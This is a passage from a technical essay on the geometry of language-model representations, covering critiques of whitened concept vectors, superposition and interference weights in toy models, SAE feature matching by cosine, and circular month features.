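Golechha and colleagues ran the original code on categories that shouldn't have this structure. One set consisted of emotions, including the opposites joy and sadness, and another of five nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". The plots showed the same orthogonality as for animals, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices. Replacing Gemma's unembeddings with an untrained random matrix produced the same shapes. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the published results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

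Their proof starts with a vocabulary no larger than the number of dimensions, where whitening can make all the tokens exactly orthogonal. Take six tokens, a to f, with whitened vectors *e*₁ to *e*₆ that are orthogonal and have length 1. Declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and let a be the only member of a subcategory called "lant". The vectors that satisfy the theory are

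$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(e_1 + e_2 + e_3), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = e_1,$$

and the orthogonality between parent and child follows at once:

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

Any other grouping of the six letters would work equally well.

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its tokens orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the result still holds approximately, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. One can make this more precise without assuming that the vectors are random. Whitened unembeddings have the identity matrix as their covariance, so for any direction *w* of length 1,

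$$\text{average over tokens of } (w \cdot g_i)^2 = w^\top I\, w = 1.$$

The average squared length of the *g*ᵢ is *d*, the number of dimensions. If every *g*ᵢ had this squared length, the root-mean-square cosine between *w* and a token would be exactly 1/√*d*, the value for random directions. For Gemma-2B it would be 0.022, regardless of what the model had learned. A direction could still have a high cosine with some tokens if its cosines with the rest were smaller, so the pairs that are not orthogonal can still be informative.

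The simplex is even easier to explain. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and in general *k* points form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space through the others. Five categories in 2,048 dimensions would almost certainly form one.

### The reply and the shuffled vocabulary

The exchange began with an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. Park replied that the post had plotted emotions without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated from the post's word lists, sadness had a cosine of 0.22 with joy and 0.68 with the difference between sadness and joy. The 0.68 shows that sadness and joy don't have the relation predicted for a parent and child, but it isn't evidence that they are closely related, since two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

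A cosine of 0.22 is about ten standard deviations above chance in 2,048 dimensions, so the vectors for joy and sadness are somewhat similar, perhaps because both are emotions. The original authors argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make both words more likely, and that their vectors shouldn't be expected to point in opposite directions. Golechha and colleagues object that orthogonal opposites make it impossible to steer both ways, but under the theory one would steer with the difference between the two vectors, which works in either direction.

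Park conceded that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the revised version includes several. The most informative baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich". The table shows the results for nouns in Gemma-2B.

| Measurement | Original unembeddings | Shuffled unembeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words projected onto their category's vector (theory: 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
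| Cosine between sibling categories, such as bird and mammal | clearly positive | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, using all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with a separate 70% sample of words for each category | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The third row supports the objection, and Park and colleagues explain why. Suppose the child has *n* words, the parent has *N* words including those *n*, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the words' vectors are orthogonal to each other and all have squared length *d*, the parent vector's dot products with the child vector and with itself are both *d*/*N*. The difference between the two vectors is therefore orthogonal to the parent vector simply because the parent contains the child's words.

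This identity does not hold for separate samples, because the parent's dot product with itself is *d*/(0.7*N*), while its dot product with the child is still *d*/*N* on average. If the parent has two to four times as many words as the child, the cosine should be between −0.24 and −0.16, which matches the shuffled result. For real categories the cosine stays near 0, presumably because their words share a component that changes little from one sample to the next.

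Another baseline replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moves far from 0. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that high dimensions don't explain the orthogonality, but high dimensions would produce this result. If the child and the random parent are orthogonal and have the same length, the child minus the parent has a cosine of −0.71 with the parent, because the difference includes the negative of the parent.

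The strongest evidence for the theory is therefore that a category's vector predicts words left out of its estimation, and that this prediction fails when the words are shuffled. This also answers a reader of the second post who objected that mammal words must land in the mammal corner of a plot whose axes come from those same words. The simplex shape is still uninformative, but its size may be informative. Another reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and again found simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. Park also points out that the theory predicts that words will be concentrated at the corners, and admits that they are slightly dispersed in practice.

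Even where these results hold, they apply only to the output layer. Whitening with the unembeddings relies on the softmax that connects them to the final activation, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same whitened space, also defined through the output layer.

### A test of transport between languages

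Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, asked whether whitening helps to carry a concept from one language to another. They whiten the source concept *v* using the unembeddings of tokens in its language, rotate it to match the target language, and undo the whitening with the target's covariance:

$$\hat v = \Sigma_{\text{target}}^{1/2}\, Q^\top\, \Sigma_{\text{source}}^{-1/2}\, v.$$

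*Q* is the rotation that best aligns the two languages. The score is the cosine between the result and the same concept's direction in the target language, and it is compared with the score from a rotation without whitening.

The comparison needs a control because whitening both stretches or shrinks directions by certain amounts and selects which directions get which amount. Acharya and colleagues separate these two effects with a matched-spectrum test. They write the covariance as *UΛU*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are its eigenvectors and *Λ* contains the variances along them, and replace *U* with a random rotation. Whitening with the resulting covariance stretches and shrinks by the same amounts as whitening with the real one, but along arbitrary directions.

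Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat plain rotation 50.3% of the time. Whitening with the fake covariance, averaged over five random rotations, beat plain rotation 51.0% of the time. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.95). The mean gains in cosine were 0.0009 with the real covariance and 0.0010 with the fake one. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the covariance's specific directions don't measurably help, and that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions.

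We can't learn much from the test about which part of whitening helps, though, because neither version helped. The test also doesn't check whether separable concepts are orthogonal within one language. Its covariance differs from the original one, too. It isn't centred, so it depends on the arbitrary shift of the unembeddings, and it has 0.1 added to every eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues were much smaller than 0.1 before this addition, both the real and the fake covariance are close to a multiple of the identity, and whitening does almost nothing.

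The study also applies *Σ*^(−1/2), the rule for unembeddings, to concept directions that come from activations. To preserve the scores, activations must instead be multiplied by *Σ*^(1/2). The test therefore stretches the directions that the original proposal would shrink. A fairer test of the causal inner product would use *Σ*^(1/2) or take the concept directions from unembeddings.

### Concepts in the low-variance directions

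The same study found that concept directions taken from activations lie mostly where the unembeddings vary little. One way to measure this is to take the eigenvectors of the unembedding covariance in order, from highest variance to lowest, until they account for half of a vector's squared length. On average, the eigenvectors needed to reach that point held 93% of the total variance for concept directions and 76% for random ones. But in two small Llama models concept directions were no different from random ones, and in OLMoE they were closer to the high-variance end.

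Subtracting the activations of two similar words could produce this pattern by cancelling large components they share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with SAE decoder directions and linear probes, and again found negative scores on a related measure, which they interpret as concentration in the low-variance directions. But random directions also score negatively on this measure. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175, so the probes add little support in that model.

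Concept directions computed from the unembeddings, by contrast, lay more in the high-variance directions than differences between random tokens did. Acharya and colleagues call this a dual geometry and suggest that the transformer rotates concepts from one region to the other during processing. The causal inner product offers a simpler explanation. It predicts that the steering vector for an unembedding direction *u* is *Σ*⁻¹*u*, and multiplying by *Σ*⁻¹ shrinks the high-variance components most. With variances of 100 and 1, the unembedding direction (10, 1) corresponds to the steering vector (0.1, 1), which lies almost entirely along the low-variance axis. The original theory therefore roughly predicts the dual geometry, although the failed transport test prompted the search for it.

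### Eight languages and the random control

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied the causal inner product to the 28 pairwise contrasts among eight languages, four Germanic and four Romance. It used Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and estimated each contrast from translated word pairs. Contrasts with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal. The paper acknowledges that whitening in high dimensions can produce this by itself, so it focuses on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages.

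This interpretation needs more support from its evidence than the conclusion drawn from the transport test does. Acharya and colleagues look for a benefit from the covariance as a whole, while Marinov and colleagues look at which pairs depart from the orthogonality that whitening imposes on average. The two results are compatible, since related languages can overlap even if whitening doesn't help to carry concepts between them. In the steering experiments, adding a language direction shifted the log-odds of individual words as intended but gave only limited control over the generated text.

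Marinov and colleagues also report that the languages in each family form a simplex, but four nonsense categories would form one too. It is more informative that closely related languages lie nearer to each other within the simplex, though shared spelling could account for some of this. The Spanish and Portuguese words for "house" are both "casa", so they share a token and its unembedding. Suppose the English–Spanish and German–Portuguese contrasts each use 20 word pairs, and five of the Spanish words also appear in the Portuguese list. Even if all the unembeddings were random, the two contrasts would have a cosine of about 5/40, or 0.125, which is more than six standard deviations above chance in Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions.

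Running the same measure on random weights would show how much of the overlap arises in this way. This run keeps the real word lists, replaces the unembeddings with random vectors, whitens again and recomputes every cosine. A second run keeps the trained weights and replaces the concepts with random word lists that have the same lengths, number of shared words and nesting as the real ones. It shows what the trained vocabulary produces for meaningless groupings. In both runs, the directions should be estimated from one sample of words and tested on another, because nested categories otherwise look orthogonal whatever their words mean.

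## More features than dimensions: how overlapping directions cancel

Like Gemma-2B's token vectors, features in superposition can't all have orthogonal directions. When several features are active at once, their directions partly add up and partly cancel, so the cosine between two activation vectors depends on the angles between feature directions as well as on which features are active.

### A network that has to share dimensions

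The standard example is the toy model that Elhage and colleagues published in 2022. Its input *x* is a list of *n* features, each of which is 0 with probability *S* and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a layer with fewer than *n* dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

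Column *W*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *b* holds one learned constant per feature. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, weighted by each feature's importance. The entry of *W*ᵀ*W* for features *i* and *j* is the dot product *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ, the amount that feature *j* at strength 1 adds to the output for feature *i* before the ReLU. Because the same matrix encodes and decodes the features, only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer preserve *W*ᵀ*W*, and these don't change the cosines between feature directions.

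Without the ReLU, the best network gives the most important features orthogonal directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the same thing happens as long as the features are active most of the time. As they become rarer, the network fits in more of them, at first in opposite pairs and then in other shapes. Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets by

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

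where *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has a value of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has ½. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at ½, ⅔ (three features in a triangle), ⅖ (five in a pentagon) and a few other fractions.

The ReLU reduces the error caused by features sharing dimensions. If feature *j* is active alone and *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ is negative, the reading of feature *i* is negative, and the ReLU sets it to 0, the correct value. If the dot product is positive, feature *i* gets a false reading, but a negative bias can remove that reading if it is small.

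Elhage and colleagues suspected that such tidy shapes were partly specific to the toy model. Making one feature of a pentagon rarer distorted the shape and eventually collapsed it into two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature at zero. The shapes also disappear when there are many features and each is very rare. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found that every feature overlapped slightly with many others when 20 dimensions held 160 features, each of them zero 99% of the time.

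### Five features in a plane

A regular pentagon appears when the toy model has five equally important features, two dimensions, and features that are each active 5% of the time. Treat the directions as unit vectors 72 degrees apart and number them 0 to 4. Neighbours have a cosine of 0.31, and features two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. If features 0 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation vector is

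$$W_0 + W_2 = 2\cos(72^\circ)\, W_1 \approx 0.62\, W_1.$$

It points exactly along feature 1, which is not active. Other combinations are just as misleading:

| Active in the first input | Active in the second input | Shared features | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1 | none | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 3 | none | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | feature 0 | 0.31 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 3 | feature 0 | −0.81 |

Activating all five features equally gives the zero vector, the same as activating none, and its cosine with anything is undefined.

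The network's output has the same error as the cosine. With no bias, the network gives 0.62 for feature 1 and only 0.19 for each of the two features actually present. Feature 1 alone at strength 0.62 would produce the same activation vector, so no later layer could distinguish the two inputs. The cosine of 1 therefore accurately reflects what the network can compute from this point on, and is wrong only about which features were in the input.

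These errors add little to the training loss because they are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time independently of the others, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and 2% have two. Only about 1% of inputs activate exactly two features that aren't neighbours, and all five are active about once in three million inputs. Two features are also confused exactly with a third only when they are equally strong. With feature 0 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.5, the cosine between their sum and feature 1 drops to 0.70.

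These figures assume independent features. The toy model tends to arrange features that never occur together so that they interfere negatively. Features that often occur together end up orthogonal or, if there are too few dimensions, side by side, where their interference can help.

### Opposite pairs and the lost sign

The simplest case of superposition is two features in one dimension. With *W* = (1, −1), the activation is *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the network reconstructs feature 1 as ReLU(*h*) and feature 2 as ReLU(−*h*). It recovers the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly. The input (1, 1) gives *h* = 0, so the network outputs 0 for both features.

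The cosine between the two directions is −1, but the features aren't opposite in meaning. They could be Korean text and academic citations. When only feature 2 is active, the ReLU discards the negative value, so feature 1 reads 0, just as it does when nothing is active. A linear probe would keep the negative value, which might make citations look like the opposite of Korean.

To check whether an SAE has found a known feature, researchers often use the absolute value of the cosine, which hides such pairs. Bal tested this on a toy model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. The SAE had 128 entries. For each input, it kept the four largest and set any negative ones to zero. Every feature had a decoder direction with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90, so by the usual standard the SAE had found all 22. But two of the matched entries, with cosines of −0.9997 and −0.9998, were never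 active in 500 inputs that contained their feature. Each of these two features had an almost exactly opposite partner in the toy model, and the matched entry was active whenever the partner was.

Bal concludes that the SAE learned one entry for each shared axis, but the matching rule keeps only the entry with the largest absolute cosine. With 128 entries for 22 features, another entry could point in the right direction with a slightly lower cosine and respond to the missing feature. The experiment therefore shows that matching by absolute cosine can select the wrong entry, but not that the SAE lacks the right one. The sign also matters for steering. Forcing the matched entries to negative values raised the missing features' outputs, whereas an earlier version of Bal's code, which ignored the sign, measured an effect of exactly zero in a test case.

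In language models, a cosine near −1 between SAE features often has a different cause. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied SAE features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens in Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Most of those active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. In one such pair, the two features are opposite halves of a single quantity. Their combined activation closely followed the uncertainty of Gemma's next-token predictions, and removing one of the pair's directions from the residual stream made those predictions more certain.

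Sun and colleagues found the pairs by multiplying the cosine between two encoder directions by the cosine between the corresponding decoder directions. This product is close to 1 when both cosines are near −1, but also when both are near 1, as they are for two copies of the same feature, so they had to check separately that no such copies existed. An absolute cosine near 1 could indicate copies, two halves of one quantity, or unrelated features that share a dimension. A negative sign rules out copies. Telling the other two cases apart requires looking at inputs, because unrelated features can occur together, as when Korean text contains a citation, but a model can't be both certain and uncertain about the same token.

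### Interference weights

Dot products like those in *W*ᵀ*W* occur wherever one part of a network writes a vector that another part reads. If a token adds the vector *e*ᵢ to the residual stream and a possible next token has the unembedding *u*ⱼ, the first token directly adds *u*ⱼ·*e*ᵢ to the second one's score. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network never stores it separately. Like the dot product of a probe and a steering vector, it stays the same under every change of coordinates that preserves the network's function.

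In a narrow residual stream, a network can't choose all its virtual weights independently, so some are by-products of others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. In the pentagon, each feature should ideally affect only its own reading, so 20 of the 25 entries of *W*ᵀ*W* are interference. When Olah and colleagues trained a larger toy model from two random starting points, only the useful weights matched between the two runs. In a harder version, 128 features in 16 dimensions had to influence one another in a prescribed way. The useful and interference weights in that version overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

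In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 sparse features trained to reproduce the layer's output, then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

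They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the predicted probabilities. For a weight *w* that leads to the score of token *j*, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2 \cdot \text{average of } s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j),$$

where *s* is how active the source is and *p*ⱼ is the probability of token *j*. A large weight has almost no effect if the model gives its target a probability near 0 whenever the source is active. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. It is negative for a harmful weight.

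One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect of this weight is harmful. But its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other contributions keep the probability of "utions" low. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "E" in second place. By contrast, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and led to Chinese characters and punctuation.

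How much of the network is interference depends on how interference is defined. Turner and colleagues define it as any virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% harmful, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The share is higher if weights with little effect also count as interference, since removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The total harm from the harmful weights in the sample was only about 8% of the total benefit from the helpful ones, although these effects were measured one weight at a time and may not add up when many weights are removed together.

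Large weights can also cancel. One feature in this model responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text. Position reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. When one rose by 1, the other fell by 0.993 on average, and a linear fit explained 91% of the variance. Their sum was nearly constant and never exceeded about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The feature depends mainly on the current token and on whether the surrounding text looks like code, but someone reading only the direct weights would conclude that it depends on position. Similar cancellation can occur along paths through individual neurons.

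### Comparing whole activations

If two inputs have the feature lists *x* and *y*, the dot product of their activations is

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wy) = x^\top W^\top W\, y.$$

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that the dot product depends on both which features are present and how the network packs them. It would depend on the features alone only if *W*ᵀ*W* were the identity matrix.

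The pentagon is an extreme case, and the error may be small in a wide layer. Suppose features have random directions in 768 dimensions, and two inputs each activate 20 features equally strongly, with five in common. The cosine between the activations will be about 5/20, or 0.25, with a typical error of about 1/√768, or 0.04. In that case, a high cosine is good evidence that two inputs share many features.

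The error matters more when most inputs have little in common. Liu and colleagues analyse a popular method that computes the similarity of every pair of inputs in each of two networks, then correlates the two sets of similarities. Assume that both networks represent the same 1,000 uncorrelated features in 100 dimensions, but along independent random directions. Two inputs typically have a true similarity of around 1/√1000, while packing adds an error of around 1/√100. The features account for a share of the variance equal to

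$$\frac{1/1000}{1/1000 + 1/100} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09,$$

and this is also the correlation between the networks, even though they represent exactly the same features. Two networks with 500 dimensions that share only half of their 1,000 features would score higher, at about 0.17. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations.

Independent random directions are close to a worst case. The cosines between token vectors correlated strongly across most GPT-2 models, so separately trained networks can arrange their features similarly.

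Recovering the active features first can remove the distortion. In the pentagon, the cosine between the true feature lists is 0 for "0 and 2" and "1", and 0.71 for "0 and 2" and "0". But an SAE's only input is the activation vector. When features 0 and 2 are active, that vector is 0.62 *W*₁, and the simplest explanation for it is feature 1 alone, which is wrong. Recovery is reliable only if few enough features are active at once. With suitably spread directions, the number of dimensions needed grows like *k* ln(*n*/*k*), where *k* is the number of active features out of *n*. For 50 active features out of 24,576, this is about 310 times a constant.

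Liu and colleagues tested feature recovery on simulated networks. When they trained the encoder on the true features, the features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, as long as there were enough dimensions. SAEs trained only on activations did somewhat worse, but still far better than comparing the raw activations. An earlier study, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, also reports that vision networks agreed more with each other and with brains when neurons were replaced with SAE features.

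The evidence from real networks is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that, for pairs of trained vision models, one model's SAE features usually predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. However, they had trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's features, and had given them twice as many features as the models had dimensions. These choices would probably improve the predictions even without superposition.

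Even a perfectly recovered list of features can miss effects that the raw activation would predict, because later layers receive the activation with its interference still in it. Comparing feature lists also treats any two different features as unrelated, so an input about January would be no more similar to one about February than to one about July.

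## Months of the year in a circle: angles that carry meaning

If twelve directions are evenly spaced around a circle, one for each month in calendar order, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart. January then has a cosine of 0.87 with February, 0 with April and −1 with July, so the cosine between two months shows how far apart they are in the calendar. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found circles like this in two language models, using a search that used no information about the calendar. This is probably the best evidence that angles between features can carry meaning.

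### Finding the circles

The search grouped SAE features by the cosines between their decoder directions. For Mistral 7B, whose SAE had 65,536 features, Engels and colleagues linked each feature to the two with the highest cosines to it, deleted links below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. January and July can share a cluster even if their cosine is low, because a chain of neighbouring months connects them. The team sorted GPT-2's roughly 25,000 features into 1,000 clusters with a standard clustering algorithm. They then rebuilt activation vectors from one cluster's features at a time and plotted the rebuilt vectors along their directions of greatest variance.

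A search through about 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral found days and months in both models, each in calendar order around a circle. In Mistral, "winter" fell between December and January. The researchers chose the clusters and the plotting planes by eye, but chance can't explain the order of the months. There are about 20 million ways to order twelve points around a circle, ignoring starting point and direction. For seven days there are only 360, so the days are weaker evidence.

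The circle usually appeared in the second and third directions of greatest variance, because the first tracked how strongly the cluster was active. The months therefore share a component, which changes their raw cosines. If this component is as long as the circle's radius, the cosine between months *δ* degrees apart is (1 + cos *δ*)/2. That gives 0.93 for January and February and 0 for January and July, so opposite months look unrelated.

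### Moving a month around the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circles. They gave 144 prompts such as "Four months from January is" to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama completed 143 correctly and Mistral completed 125. On 49 similar prompts about days of the week, Llama got 29 right and Mistral got 31.

The researchers fitted a circle to the activations at the month's token, within the five directions of greatest variance. They moved the activation to another month's place on the circle, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average value, and compared the scores of the old and new answers. In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other month.

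The fitting step uses the calendar order, which is a weakness for the days because seven points in five dimensions are easy to fit to a circle in almost any order. If all five dimensions distinguished the days, a scrambled order would still fit about five-sixths of the variance on average. A second test on Mistral used the plane that clustering had found in layer 8, which leaves much less freedom. The new answer beat the old one by 2.01 points on average with this plane, compared with 2.58 with the fitted circle. When the researchers applied both layer-8 versions in layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the clustering plane, but the two answers were level with the fitted circle.

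So the later layers use this plane to identify the day or month. They may not depend on the months being in order, since they could also distinguish twelve points scattered over the plane. GPT-2 also has a circle of months, but it answered only 10 of the 144 questions correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing among the months would give.

### Would random directions do as well?

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a 2024 post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, Jake Mendel used the circles to argue more broadly that superposition does not explain how features are arranged. If superposition fully explained a layer, one could rebuild it from a list of its features and the inputs on which each is active. Each feature could be given a random direction, nearly orthogonal to the others, and the copy should be as useful to the rest of the network as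 the original.

In that copy, January would be no closer to February than to July. If features overlapped only for lack of room, the original angles would have been arbitrary too, and the copy would lose nothing. But in real networks, related features cluster together and the months appear in calendar order. Mendel concludes that the list of features leaves out something important. He considers the order stronger evidence than the high cosines between days, and leaves open whether a better theory would add to superposition or replace it.

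A reviewer of the post accepts most of this but objects to Mendel's concession that the description might include the correlations between features, which record how often they are active together. The reviewer argues that a full table of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves and already contains all the interesting structure.

Mendel had doubted whether such a table counts as understanding. For 25,000 features, it would have about 300 million entries. The table for the months may be much simpler, because if the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are, six numbers can replace the 66 pairwise correlations. The objection therefore holds if a simple rule explains the correlations and the correlations explain the angles.

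### Why correlated features can help each other

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that superposition itself can produce ordered arrangements when features are correlated. They trained the ReLU autoencoder from the toy model of superposition on real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of independent random features. They dropped common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the remaining words. Each sample was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, recording whether each word occurred anywhere in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). This discards word order, but the features are known exactly and their correlations are those of real text.

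For a single word *i*, the toy model's formula splits into two parts besides the bias:

$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. When both are present, each gets ½ from its own signal and ½ from the other word's interference, which add up to the correct value of 1. When both are absent, each gets 0. If the words were independent, the same weights would give ½ for both words whenever only one was present.

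Sharing also keeps the weights small. The squared weights in this example add up to 1, while two separate dimensions would need 2. In general, if a network gives each of *d* words a direction of length about 1 and uses the ReLU to remove interference, its squared weights add up to about *d*. A network that projects the words onto the *m* directions in which they vary most needs only *m*. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are 10,000 and 1,000. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours sharing, as does a narrow layer, which can't give every word its own dimension.

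Prieto and colleagues saw both effects. With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. In a smaller experiment with twelve artificial "months", the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With twelve dimensions the months became orthogonal. In this kind of network, then, directions overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them all orthogonal, and correlation determines which ones overlap.

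### December, Christmas and all twelve months

The real months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and plotting the months along their two directions of greatest variance in the raw word lists already gives a circle. "Christmas" points towards the months it tends to occur with, so "December" adds to its reconstruction. This contribution is necessary because the reconstruction of "Christmas" is just 0.2 when it is the only word in the input. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained the word.

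What happens if a text mentions every month? Treat the circle as perfect and suppose that "Christmas" points the same way as "December" within its plane. If December contributes an amount *c*, a month *k* places away contributes *c* cos(30°*k*):

| Months | Contribution of each |
|---|---|
| December | *c* |
| November, January | 0.87*c* |
| October, February | 0.5*c* |
| September, March | 0 |
| August, April | −0.5*c* |
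| July, May | −0.87*c* |
| June | −*c* |

The twelve contributions add up to zero, so a list of all the months, which is no evidence of Christmas, does not produce a Christmas reading. In the trained network, the contributions almost cancelled. If a text mentions December without Christmas, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading.

Rarer words depend even more on their context. The network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when the word appears alone, but it explains more than half of the word's variance when correlated words are present. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained fell into sensible clusters. A word's direction can therefore reflect the words it appears with even when the network represents the word itself poorly.

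This autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, a much simpler task than predicting text. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words seen so far, which still means recovering words. They don't yet have a full mathematical account of when a network shares directions and when it filters out interference.

### Deriving the circle from word counts

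Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings such as word2vec. These models learn approximately from the table

$$M_{ij} = \ln \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other and *P*ᵢ is the overall frequency of word *i*. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two word vectors equals their entry in the table.

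Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. Replacing each month by the next one then leaves every dot product unchanged, so it amounts to a rotation or reflection of the whole set. Twelve such steps return every month to its starting place. In any plane that this movement rotates, each step must therefore be a multiple of 30 degrees. Apart from a constant factor, month *t* has the coordinates

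$$\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,(\cos 30^\circ t,\ \sin 30^\circ t), \quad \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,(\cos 60^\circ t,\ \sin 60^\circ t), \quad \ldots$$

If *C*(*k*) is the table's entry for months *k* places apart, the sizes are *λ*ₙ = Σₖ *C*(*k*) cos(30°*nk*), summed over all twelve values of *k*. On Wikipedia, *C* falls roughly exponentially as the months get further apart, which makes *λ*₁ the largest. A plot of the two main directions therefore shows the months in a circle, and the terms with higher *n* add ripples outside that plane. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including one that gives the "circle of fifths" among musical chords.

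This largely confirms the reviewer's objection for the months, since a table that follows a simple rule produces the whole arrangement. It also supports Mendel on one point, because the circle here doesn't depend on a shortage of dimensions. These vectors have to reproduce the associations between words, so the months would still form a circle in a very wide model, whereas in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder they would become orthogonal. Language models predict words from their context, which is arguably closer to reproducing word associations than to the autoencoder's task. Karkada and colleagues found that their formulas matched the arrangement of months inside large language models well, although their proof covers only word embeddings.

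The months form a circle even without data on how often they occur together. When the researchers deleted all the month–month entries from a table of 25,000 words, vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more in some seasons than in others, and their associations with each month are enough to restore the circle. The angle between January and February therefore depends on the whole vocabulary, although number words, which have no season, could not restore the circle.

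### Clusters across a whole dictionary

Months are a favourable example of the link between angles and co-occurrence. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) tested the link more widely in *The Geometry of Concepts*, using an SAE with about 16,000 features in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active within the same 256-token block. They then clustered the features twice, once by how often they were active together and once by the cosines between their decoder directions.

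The agreement between the two clusterings was 954 standard deviations above the level obtained by shuffling the cluster labels. A simple classifier also predicted a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its decoder direction 74 standard deviations better than with random directions. With only two clusters, one contained mostly features for code and mathematics and the other mostly features for English prose.

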